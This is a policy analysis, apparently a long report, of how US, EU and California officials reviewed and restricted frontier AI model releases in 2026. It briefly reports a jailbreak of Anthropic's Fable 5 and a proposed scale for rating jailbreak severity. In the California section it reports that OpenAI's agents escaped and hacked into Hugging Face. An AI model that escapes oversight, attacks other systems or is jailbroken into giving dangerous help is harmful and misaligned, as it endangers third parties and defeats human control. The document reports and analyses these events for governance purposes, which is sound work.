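| Legal force | Binding, with civil and criminal penalties | None |
| Timing | Three days after release | Before release |
| Who had access meanwhile | Nobody for two weeks, then over 100 US institutions (Mythos 5 only) | About 20 approved partners, then more |
| Wait for general access | About 18 days (Fable 5) | 13 days |
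| What the company changed | A new filter, plus three broad commitments | "Many changes", not disclosed |

The waits were much closer in length than the difference in legal force would suggest. Anthropic still lost more, because it had to withdraw a product that customers were already using.

On launch day, Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" in which OpenAI made "many changes" (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.*). He considered government testing good if the process was "understandable, fair and quick", and expected the next release to go more smoothly because OpenAI now understood how to handle it. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had publicly objected to making such a process the default. As OpenAI's chief executive, Altman will need the same officials' goodwill for the next model, so his praise is weak evidence that the process worked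 well. His remark about the next release is more informative because it suggests that OpenAI learned things about officials' expectations that it did not share.

The White House denied having approved anything. An official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions on releases "rest entirely with the companies" (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). This is accurate as a statement of law, but it is hard to reconcile with Altman's account that officials approved individual customers.

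### How serious a jailbreak has to be

Anthropic and the government largely agreed on what Amazon's researchers had done but not on how much it mattered. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI official, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". When Anthropic gave the same task to other models, many weaker ones, including OpenAI's older GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration exploit. The security executive Katie Moussouris, who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask.

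Anthropic deliberately sets its filters to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones get through, and it made this safety margin unusually wide for Fable 5. A successful jailbreak may therefore unlock only harmless material. Because a more cautious developer blocks more requests, testers have more to unlock, and the developer could look less safe to an official who simply counts successful jailbreaks.

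According to Anthropic, the industry had no agreed way to describe a jailbreak's severity, so developers had no common standard for what to fix first and governments had none for when to act. Ordinary software has one, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. Anthropic began drafting an equivalent with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It proposed four questions:

- How far does the jailbreak take a user beyond what existing tools can do?
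- How many different kinds of attack does it help with?
- How much work does it take to turn the result into a real attack?
- How easily can someone find or obtain the technique?

If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's jailbreak would score close to zero on the first question. But the answer depends on which other models are available, so a jailbreak would count as less severe on this scale whenever a competitor released an equally capable model, even if the jailbreak could still do the same harm. Officials who worry about the total help available to attackers may not accept that. The developer also has an interest in a low score for its own model. And even with an agreed score, officials would still have to decide how high it must be before they order a recall.

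### What other developers could take from the two cases

An unnamed official gave the most useful clue, telling Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration. The explanation for the GPT-5.6 request used the same standard. That standard would also explain why the government left GPT-5.5 alone, even though that model could find the same vulnerabilities as the jailbroken Fable 5. But officials gave no measure of "Mythos level", so a developer whose model does better than Mythos on some tests and worse on others would have to ask.

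Anthropic's experience also suggests that a developer should not treat silence as approval. Anthropic notified officials before the launch, and three days after the launch they ordered the models restricted. OpenAI waited until officials were satisfied. A cautious developer would now seek a clear answer before launch and have someone ready to pause a model if the government asks. It might also build a way to verify users' nationality, so that an order to cut off foreigners would not force it to cut off everyone.

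HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) concludes that cooperation may bring faster and better results than a lawsuit. Anthropic got its models back in 18 days without suing, but one case cannot show that a lawsuit would have been slower. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada had sued a week before the controls ended, which may have added to the pressure.

Developers also have to judge how much the government's treatment of Anthropic depended on its existing dispute with the company. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled it a supply chain risk, a designation Anthropic was fighting in court. Officials also held back OpenAI, which had no such dispute with them, and this suggests that the dispute was not the only reason they intervened. But they ordered Anthropic to act, while they only made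 a request to OpenAI. With only two cases, developers cannot tell whether that difference reflects politics, Anthropic's earlier refusal to withdraw the model, or the fact that Fable 5 was already in public use.

Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick on June 18 whether Commerce had judged all models by one standard, what it would take to lift the restrictions, and what guidance other developers could rely on (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). They requested an answer by June 26. Lutnick lifted the controls on June 30 in a letter that set no criteria for other developers.

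### Different objections

Officials defended both interventions on security grounds. Kessler denied that the order rested on a phone call and said it followed the government's own evaluation of the risks, which Kessler attributed to CAISI. A Commerce spokesman pointed to how quickly the department had resolved the matter. Speed is the best argument for a letter of this kind, because months of rulemaking would be far too slow if a public model really were helping foreign intelligence services break into power grids. That argument depends on the danger being real, and officials did not publish the evaluation.

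On June 15, a day before Bloomberg published the letter, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. Rozenshtein's main complaint was that the order had no standards behind it, and he said Congress should write some if the government is going to switch models on and off. Lawyers who had the letter's text were more sceptical of the authority. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) noted that BIS had consistently treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control, and that the cited rule concerns military intelligence in particular countries, while the order covered every foreigner. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* called it a considerable stretch to treat a chatbot's reply as a release of the model's technology, since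 the user never sees the model's weights or code.

The R Street Institute, a think tank, objected to the control itself. It argued that the order could not achieve its stated aim, because users can hide their location with commercial software and Americans can pass a model's answers to anyone. It also argued that singling out a disfavoured firm without published criteria invites gaming and selective compliance. The enforcement argument is only partly right, because a ban on foreign accounts would be feasible with more notice. According to HSF Kramer, Anthropic later changed its privacy policy so that it could collect data on nationality, which would make such a ban possible to enforce, though it would not stop Americans from forwarding answers.

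In June, Sacks defended the order to Anthropic as a reluctant last resort against a company that had put its consumer product ahead of safety. But after the request to OpenAI, Sacks warned that the country would depart from President Trump's pro-innovation strategy "at our peril", as Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* reported. These positions are consistent if the first case was an exception for an uncooperative firm and the second was the start of a routine. Sacks worries more about competition with China than about fairness or legal authority, and clearer rules would not remove that worry if they also delayed releases. The same article cited two security evaluations in which Chinese systems had caught up with the best American models on cybersecurity. If those results hold, withholding an American model hinders attackers less than it appears to, while defenders who rely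 on that model still lose it.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepted that dangerous models probably need government oversight but called this version arbitrary because it came after release and followed no formal test. Anthropic similarly wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models through a process set by statute. At the July hearing, Kessler expected the government to develop more rules for frontier releases. But Kessler told a Republican who favoured writing rules over reactive enforcement that more regulation did not equate "to more national security."

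## The unpublished US framework for reviewing models before release

While officials dealt with Anthropic and OpenAI case by case, the White House was writing a general procedure for reviewing new models. On August 3, 2026, an official confirmed that this framework was final but didn't describe its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The framework is unpublished, although the executive order that called for it is public.

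### The text of Executive Order 14409

According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, President Trump was due to sign an earlier draft of the order on May 21 but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns. The draft would have asked developers to submit their most capable models up to 90 days before public release. Companies argued that this would slow their products, and the final order cut the period to 30 days, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. In May, Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI executive order seeks early government access to advanced models* (2026) had described the draft period as "at least" 90 days, which would mean that the final order also replaced a minimum with a maximum.

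Trump signed the order on June 2. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a process with four parts:

1. Agencies develop classified benchmarks for a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and choose a threshold.
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building crosses the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and others. A model that crosses it is a covered frontier model.
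3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days.
4. The developer and the government choose trusted partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days in the order come before the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", so the public may wait longer. Many summaries instead describe them as a wait before public release. A developer that gave the government the full 30 days and then ran a 13-day partner preview, like OpenAI's for GPT-5.6, would launch publicly 43 days after handing over its model.

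The order covers who designates a model, how long the government may have it and who gets it next. It sets no standard for how safe the model must be and no procedure for when reviewers object, so a developer can learn those things only from the reviewers.

The order also includes a disclaimer that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The disclaimer does not rule out blocking a release, because it applies only to that section and another clause preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers to restrict Anthropic's models ten days after Trump signed the order. The order also creates no rights enforceable against the government, so a developer could not sue under it if a review took 60 days.

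In July, the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned Congress that a voluntary system could leave gaps if major developers declined to take part, the criteria were too narrow or the review was too short. It added that participating companies might face more probing questions about a model's architecture, training data and safety testing. Banks' experience suggests that developers would treat some of those questions as instructions.

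Voluntary testing began before the order. Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, access to major new models before and after release. Those agreements did not provide for public reporting of the results or include every frontier developer.

### Published, classified and withheld

Reports about the "secret framework" often run together material that the government has classified and material that it has simply chosen not to publish.

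| Material | Status | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Published | Everyone |
| Benchmarks for cyber capabilities | Classified by the order | Officials with clearance; they may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" |
| The framework, which sets out how developers and the government work together | Apparently unclassified, but withheld | Officials, and companies that the White House chose to show it to |

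The order calls for a classified benchmarking process but not for a classified framework. Protect Democracy, a non-profit group suing for the framework's text under the Freedom of Information Act, relies on this difference in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026). The group has an interest in reading the order this way, but the order's wording supports the reading. So does a remark by an unnamed White House official, who said that just because something was unclassified did not mean the White House would "broadcast" it to everyone.

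There are good reasons to keep the benchmarks secret. A foreign intelligence service could learn from them which attacks most worry the US government, and developers could game a published threshold. These reasons apply much less to the procedure, because an attacker gains little from knowing which office a developer should call or when the 30 days begin.

### What the framework reportedly contains

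Nearly everything the public knows about the framework comes from unnamed people who attended White House meetings or heard about them. According to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".

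This reported definition does not quite match the order, which designates models based on cyber capabilities alone. A model excellent at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking would appear to meet the reported definition but not the order's. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, thought covered models were "best described as" general-purpose models that match or exceed today's most advanced ones, which would include models with no unusual skill at pathogen design or hacking. A developer deciding whether to contact the government could reach a different answer under each definition.

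Axios' sources also said the government would keep models in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part, and employees' access to the model would be limited during the 30 days. Fortune (2026) took this to mean the developer's own employees. If so, the limit would affect internal use, which release rules usually miss because developers often use a new model internally long before they sell it. Developers would also lose more internal use if the review came early. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible, which would reduce that loss but leave less time to fix whatever the reviewers found.

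The framework reportedly leaves out open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people who described the exemption. Axios' sources described it too, although the two outlets may have spoken to some of the same people. According to Axios, the framework includes a statement that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release.

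One argument for the exemption is that open models were still less capable than the best American closed ones, as Dahlkamp and colleagues noted. Many of the strongest open models also came from China, where developers have little reason to volunteer for review. A source quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said the framework relied on companies wanting to be in the US government's "good graces", which "China doesn't care about".

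The argument against exempting open models is that nobody can undo an open release. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 in an evening, but if it had released the weights, it could not have recalled copies from other people's computers. If open models reach the NSA's threshold, the exemption will leave out the releases for which review before launch matters most.

### How companies learned about it

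The White House shared a draft of the framework with some companies, which sent back proposed changes. The White House then presented the final version at a meeting in early August but did not let anyone scan or photograph it, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). A month later, the companies involved were essentially relying on their memory of what it said.

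Without a written copy of the framework, companies must rely on memory, which is less reliable. One company might remember that the 30 days start when the government receives a model, and another that they start when testing begins, and neither could check. A compliance officer hired later would have only a colleague's notes. If officials revise the framework, companies may not find out until a reviewer asks for something new.

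Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic attended the August 4 meeting, along with "a variety of smaller companies". Companies without an invitation had to rely on press leaks, and Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers had largely missed the preview.

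Some companies that work with open weights worried about being excluded from the framework. They told Fortune they were unsure whether they could submit their models at all, and some feared customers would prefer closed models that looked "government-approved". If so, a review that the government describes as a voluntary security measure could become a selling point available only to some developers.

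Even the companies that had seen the framework were unsure how to use it. The order had asked for ways to find out whether a model was covered, give the government access and choose trusted partners. In August, it was unclear who would count as a trusted partner. In September, Axios' sources said it was still unclear how to approach the government, who would review the models or have access to them, and how to define a covered model. One source summed up the definition as the government telling companies that they would know a new frontier model when they were making one.

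A Chinese start-up with a new chatbot can at least read a national standard, while an American start-up has no equivalent text. The American start-up has less need of one, because the US review is voluntary and Axios' sources expected many companies with less advanced systems to fall outside it. The lack of a text matters most to a company whose next model might be its first to cross the threshold.

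### The dispute over publication

Twenty-eight organizations asked Trump on September 9 to release the framework (ARI, 2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) signed first, and the others ranged from Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress on the left to Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right. They wanted the government to publish the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details, but accepted that it might have to withhold some portions for security or confidentiality.

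The groups made three main arguments. First, the public cannot hold officials accountable for a process it cannot see, especially one that could restrict its access to important technology. Second, a framework known only to the largest companies could entrench those companies and encourage regulatory capture. Third, Congress, which was considering its own AI legislation, needed to know what the administration had already set up.

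The argument about Congress is hard to rebut, because legislators cannot sensibly write a framework into law, or replace it, without reading it. The reported guest list gives some support to the argument about large companies, but the presence of smaller companies on August 4 weakens that argument a little. The letter also offers no evidence on whether private knowledge of the framework gives large developers an advantage.

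The government has given few reasons for its secrecy, and the unnamed official's refusal did not explain it. Forlini could not establish whether the White House was protecting national security, avoiding outside comments or acting for some other reason. Axios pointed out that the order does not require publication. A White House official told Axios in September that work with industry on implementation was continuing, so officials may not want to publish a procedure they expect to change.

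That would be a reason to label the text a draft, as agencies do when they ask for comments on a rule, but it would not explain why only companies could comment. The framework resembles guidance, but the companies Parrillo studied could usually read the guidance they felt obliged to follow.

There was still no sign of a release by early December.

### The task force under Jay Clayton

On October 4, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. The force would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). This group was much wider than the one the White House had invited to discuss the framework.

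The charter that the task force adopted on October 15 gave it 120 days to settle how the government should handle the technology (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). That period ends on February 12, 2027. The members asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risk, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". The White House said they did not discuss new laws or rules. Nothing made public by early December showed that they had changed the August framework.

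The task force's leaders also expected developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and one of those leaders, was to build a system for these warnings. The leaders told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". Stan's account gives no deadline for notification and no test of adequate correction, so a developer that discovers a minor jailbreak on a Friday night has to guess whether reporting it on Monday would be too late.

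Michael's system would partly fill a gap in the August framework, which included no process for companies to report publicly on incidents caused by models they had not yet released. The gap had become obvious after OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company, in July. The system would inform the government, but the public and other developers might not learn from the reports.

Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, also took charge of a working group on an accord that AI chief executives had signed with Trump in September. Trump called the accord "morally binding", a phrase with no legal meaning. But a company that had signed would find it awkward to refuse a request made in the accord's name.

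### Who controls the testers

Officials had been arguing since at least the spring about which part of the government should test models. Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026) described a struggle in May between supporters of the civilian Commerce Department and supporters of the national security agencies. Commerce's testing centre, CAISI, had just announced new testing agreements with frontier developers. Within days, its staff were told, without explanation, to take the announcement off the web.

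The order favoured the security side by giving the director of the NSA the decision on covered models. It named the Treasury, the NSA and the Department of Homeland Security's cybersecurity agency to lead the work, and gave Commerce only a consulting role. But CAISI kept testing models, including GPT-5.6 in June. It later became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

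In October, the White House planned to bring three of the centre's senior officials under its own direction, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information. They would report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy. A White House official attributed the plan to problems coordinating with Commerce. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios to help manage the centre six months earlier, so the plan may have formalized an existing arrangement.

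On November 8, an Associated Press story, carried by PBS News as *AP sources* (2026), reported that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The same story, carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), described the centre as a tiny organization that had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. It also raised concerns about the centre's independence.

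There is a practical case for the change. Developers complained that they did not know whom to approach, and testers who work closely with decision-makers can explain a result before anyone acts on it. The centre was never very independent anyway, since it already answered to Lutnick, who signed the letters restricting Anthropic's models.

Cairncross and Kratsios lead the two offices that asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. If they also direct the testers, officials who want a release delayed will supervise the people assessing whether the delay is justified. Testers may then feel pressure to find a danger, or to overlook one when the White House wants a quick launch. Outsiders could check for this if the centre published its methods and results. An informal reporting line makes checking even harder, because no document has to show who gave the testers instructions.

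US officials have also reportedly asked developers to test with American agencies before they test with the UK government's AI Security Institute. The order is consistent with this request, because the US government's 30 days come before a developer shares a covered model with any other trusted partner. In August, however, Axios' sources did not know whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner.

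A developer that follows the request would probably give British testers less time before launch, unless it postponed the launch for them. The United States has an understandable interest in seeing dangerous capabilities in American models first. But a second government would then have less chance to catch something the first one missed, and the American centre no longer publishes the research that would let others check its work.

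## Written standards and what they leave to discussion

The European Union (EU) and California already have public texts on frontier models, from which developers can learn what to document and report. Developers still have to find out from officials, or guess, how safe a model must be. The groups that asked the White House to publish its framework, however, assumed that a public text would show developers what is expected of them.

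### From the AI Act to the meeting room

The EU's AI Act applies to every provider that puts a general-purpose AI model on the European market. Providers must document their models and summarize the training data. Those with the most advanced models must also notify the European Commission and "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, dangers large enough to affect society as a whole. These duties began on August 2, 2025. Providers of models already on the market by then generally have until August 2, 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

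"Assess and mitigate" gives an engineer little to work with, so several further layers fill in the detail.

| Layer | Who produces it | Does it bind developers? | What it mainly settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | EU legislators | Yes | That providers must reduce systemic risks |
| Guidelines | The Commission | No | Which models and companies the duties cover |
| Code of practice | Independent experts, after consulting companies and others | Only those that sign, and only as a promise | The steps for assessing risks and what to write down |
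| Compliance dialogue | The Commission's AI Office and one provider | No | Whether that provider's measures are good enough |

Under the code, which the experts finished in July 2025, each developer of an advanced model writes its own safety framework, decides how much risk is acceptable and justifies its choice. It can take the headings from the code, but it has to talk to the AI Office to learn whether its limit on help with biological weapons is strict enough. Even the more routine commitments need interpreting. One is to describe how a model is meant to behave, and in March 2026 the research organization GovAI published a separate brief on what that requires.

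Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code, but Meta did not. Signing is voluntary, but the Commission attached advantages to it. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports that the guidelines promise signatories increased trust, while other providers can expect more information requests and must supply more detail. The Commission also said that, for the first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith, and would help them comply instead of reprimanding them.

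The AI Office could not enforce the duties during that year. It received information from providers and discussed with them how they assessed and reduced risks, in what the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues.

On August 2, 2026, the office gained the power to demand documents, evaluate a model (with access to its source code if necessary) and require a provider to reduce a risk. In the most serious cases, it can have a model withdrawn from the market. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, 3% would be more than €9 billion.

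The Commission played down the change in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, writing that "in one important way, nothing changes in August", because dialogue would remain its first tool and might even intensify. But dialogue carries more weight once the official can order an evaluation afterwards. By September 2026, a provider that turned down a suggestion risked a formal investigation, rather than the awkward meeting it would have risked in March.

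Under the act, the office may open a "structured dialogue" with a provider before ordering measures. If the provider offers commitments that deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding on that company and close the matter. EU competition officials settle many cases in a similar way. Other developers will learn from such a settlement only if the Commission publishes enough of the facts to show why it accepted the offer.

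Several important terms are undefined. The Commission says it may use its powers when dialogues are "not sufficient", but gives no test of sufficiency. The guidelines promise more trust and fewer requests but give no numbers, so a signatory that receives three requests in a month cannot tell whether it has lost the office's trust or everyone received three.

Christoph looks to the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, for a sign of how the AI Office will behave. The law's main duties took effect for the largest platforms in August 2023. Within months, the Commission opened a case against X, and cases against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta followed. None of these cases led to a fine in the first year, but Christoph thinks they made platforms take compliance more seriously. This is plausible, though Christoph offers no measurements. The AI Office has fewer people than the team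 that enforced the platform law. One report that Christoph cites recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

The European texts still narrow the discussion, because a provider and an official can cite the same numbered commitment and argue about whether the provider has met it. OpenAI had no comparable text to cite when the White House asked it to hold back GPT-5.6.

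### California enforces promises that developers write themselves

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, leaves even more of the content to developers. A developer with at least $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework explaining how it will manage catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Inside Global Tech (2025), a law firm's blog, lists required subjects that include how the developer protects unreleased model weights, responds to safety incidents, and manages the danger that a model used inside the company will get around oversight.

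The developer must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days. The state attorney general can seek penalties from a developer that violates its own framework or makes misleading statements about following it.

*California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) points out that SB 53 doesn't require anyone in the state government to approve a framework or set a level of safety that a model must reach before release. The attorney general is much better placed to act against a broken promise than a weak one, which gives developers a reason to promise little or to word their promises vaguely. Each specific safeguard a company commits to is another promise it can break, but if it commits only to "appropriate" safeguards, it can argue about what the word means.

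Officials would also have trouble finding out whether a developer had broken its commitments. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law provides no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) similarly criticizes SB 53 for requiring developers to disclose intentions but not to demonstrate results. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

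The first public dispute about a framework came within six weeks. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in its own framework. A watchdog group, the Midas Project, argued that this level required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods.

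OpenAI said this model could not do so, but also that it had no definitive way to measure that ability. It relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. OpenAI had therefore written the rule, interpreted it and decided from its own tests that the rule did not apply. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, which is normal practice but left other developers without an official view on whether a company may clarify an ambiguous promise in the same document that announces a new model.

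SB 53's incident-reporting rules also had a gap. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, California said the attack did not meet the law's threshold for a report (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). In August, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or testing, and to require developers to monitor them for conduct that could compromise someone else's systems (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*).

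In November, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the attack. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition law and a public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. Bonta alleges that hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI had missed or ignored signs in earlier weeks that its agents had escaped. Whatever the court decides, a developer can no longer assume that the state won't sue over an incident that falls below SB 53's threshold. Unfair competition and nuisance are open norms in Kaplow's sense, meaning that a judge decides what they require after the event.

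Bonta was also negotiating privately with OpenAI while the legislature was writing SB 53. OpenAI needed to restructure, and the attorney general could object because a charity controlled the company. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), published a month after Newsom signed SB 53, describes "extensive negotiations" that produced concessions, including a promise to prioritize safety. Anthropic and Google had no reason to make the same promise, since neither needed the attorney general's consent to restructure.

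### What remained open after a year

The November 2026 report by Singer and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, is mainly a guide to carrying out laws like SB 53, but it also reviews the first year. They describe the law's approach as "trust but verify". Developers know most about their models, so the state trusts them to design safeguards and disclose evidence, and public bodies are meant to check what they say. In the report's summary, Singer and colleagues call SB 53 a "critical first step" and credit it with inspiring similar laws in New York and Illinois.

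It also lists basic questions that California still has to settle, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed a framework has to be and how officials should sort incoming information about incidents. It urges the state to expand its capacity to evaluate models and to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The state therefore still largely lacked the means to do the verifying that "trust but verify" calls for. The contributors have inside knowledge of the subject, and some have since joined the institutions involved, one at the state office that receives incident reports and another at Anthropic.

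A developer that wants to know how much detail is enough will probably ask an official or copy a competitor's framework. It can't learn much from what other companies have told the state, because incident reports and assessments of risks from internal use are exempt from California's public records law. The exemption protects trade secrets and may encourage frank reporting, as secrecy does in bank supervision, but it also prevents the companies that have to follow the law from seeing what the state is learning.

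The state has also made some of its text hard to update. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general change by regulation which developers the bill covers. According to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill, legislators replaced that power with a request for annual recommendations, so changing the scope now takes another law. This protects developers from a sudden expansion of the scope, but if a definition stops fitting the technology, officials who want to act before the next legislative session have to use other laws or persuasion.

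*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because AI changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. California Governor Newsom's administration has decided that transparency is no longer enough. On November 18, 2026, it recommended that the state set baseline standards itself, require independent testing throughout a model's development and gain the power to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Most of these recommendations would need new legislation. If they pass, officials will have to decide what counts as adequate testing, and developers will have new questions to ask them.

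### How slow are written rules?

Officials often prefer letters and meetings because they think formal rules take too long. US legal scholars call the problem ossification. On this view, courts, Congress and the White House have added so many steps to notice-and-comment rulemaking that agencies avoid starting rules and struggle to finish the ones they start.

Two researchers at the University of Wisconsin tested this claim and found little support for it. *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (Yackee and Yackee, 2010) used data on every active federal rule-writing agency from 1983 to 2006. Their later paper, *Delay In Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (2012), reported no indication that the procedures systematically hampered agencies. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) describes a 1992 study of 150 EPA rules that found almost no link between White House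 budget office review and how long a rule took. Johnson, in *Ossification's Demise?*, found that the EPA generally finished rules within 18 months to two years and needed little more time for those subject to the most demanding procedures.

These studies can count only the rules that agencies tried to write. If an agency expects a fight and issues guidance instead, the rule it avoided isn't included in the average time. Johnson raises this problem, which could make rulemaking look fastest where agencies have given up on the hardest subjects. *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, a reply to the Yackees, argues that the Yackees also lack a good measure of when rulemaking takes too long. It suggests using the deadlines Congress sets, which agencies rarely meet, or the views of people who know an agency's work, many of whom consider ossification a serious problem.

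Both sides may be right, because ordinary rules take a year or two and difficult ones take much longer. Legal Planet (2016) gives an average of more than four years for rules that begin with an advance notice, in which an agency asks for views before it drafts anything. The notice may cause delay, or agencies may issue one mainly for rules they expect to be difficult. A binding safety standard for frontier models would be technically hard and would attract well-funded opposition, so four years is probably a better estimate than one or two.

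Even the EPA's pace would be slow for AI. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and GPT-5.6 in July. An agency that started a rule on the day of the first release would finish between August 2027 and February 2028. The delay would be a serious problem for a rule that named particular tests or scores, but it would matter much less for one that said whom to notify, how long a review may last and how to appeal, since those procedures don't depend on what the newest model can do.

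The EU's AI Act depends on detailed technical standards that were not finished on time. The Act has separate duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and companies were to meet these duties mainly by following the standards. The Commission requested the standards from Europe's standards bodies in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. They were still incomplete in November 2025, when the Commission proposed delaying the duties from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, depending on whether the standards were ready. The EU has since adopted a postponement.

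The code of practice for general-purpose models took less than ten months to draft. The drafters did not need to reach agreement through the standards bodies, and they let each developer set its own acceptable level of risk. That choice made the code quicker to write but left much of the work to the dialogues. China's technical standard for chatbots goes further and publishes numerical pass marks, but developers there still learn from officials how those marks apply to them.

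### An experiment with pollution inspectors

Written standards can leave officials with discretion. The best experimental evidence on whether they use it well comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator. The experiment covered 960 industrial plants, according to a summary of the same title by J-PAL, a research network that runs such trials.

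Plants in Gujarat have to meet written emission limits. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times a year. The researchers doubled the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group of plants and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random, so officials could not direct them to the plants they suspected most.

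The regulator carried out the extra inspections and cited more than twice as many of these plants for violations. But the plants improved their compliance only slightly. Duflo and colleagues reported in an earlier version of the study that the regulator was no more likely to find extreme polluters. The random visits mostly went to plants whose violations were too small for the regulator to punish severely.

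The researchers then used the results to model how inspectors choose plants and how plants respond. In the model's simulations, the inspections that officials chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections. This figure depends on the model's assumptions as well as the experiment. Duflo and colleagues also found that officials' judgement was valuable despite the regulator's poor information about pollution, and that better monitoring would cut emissions further.

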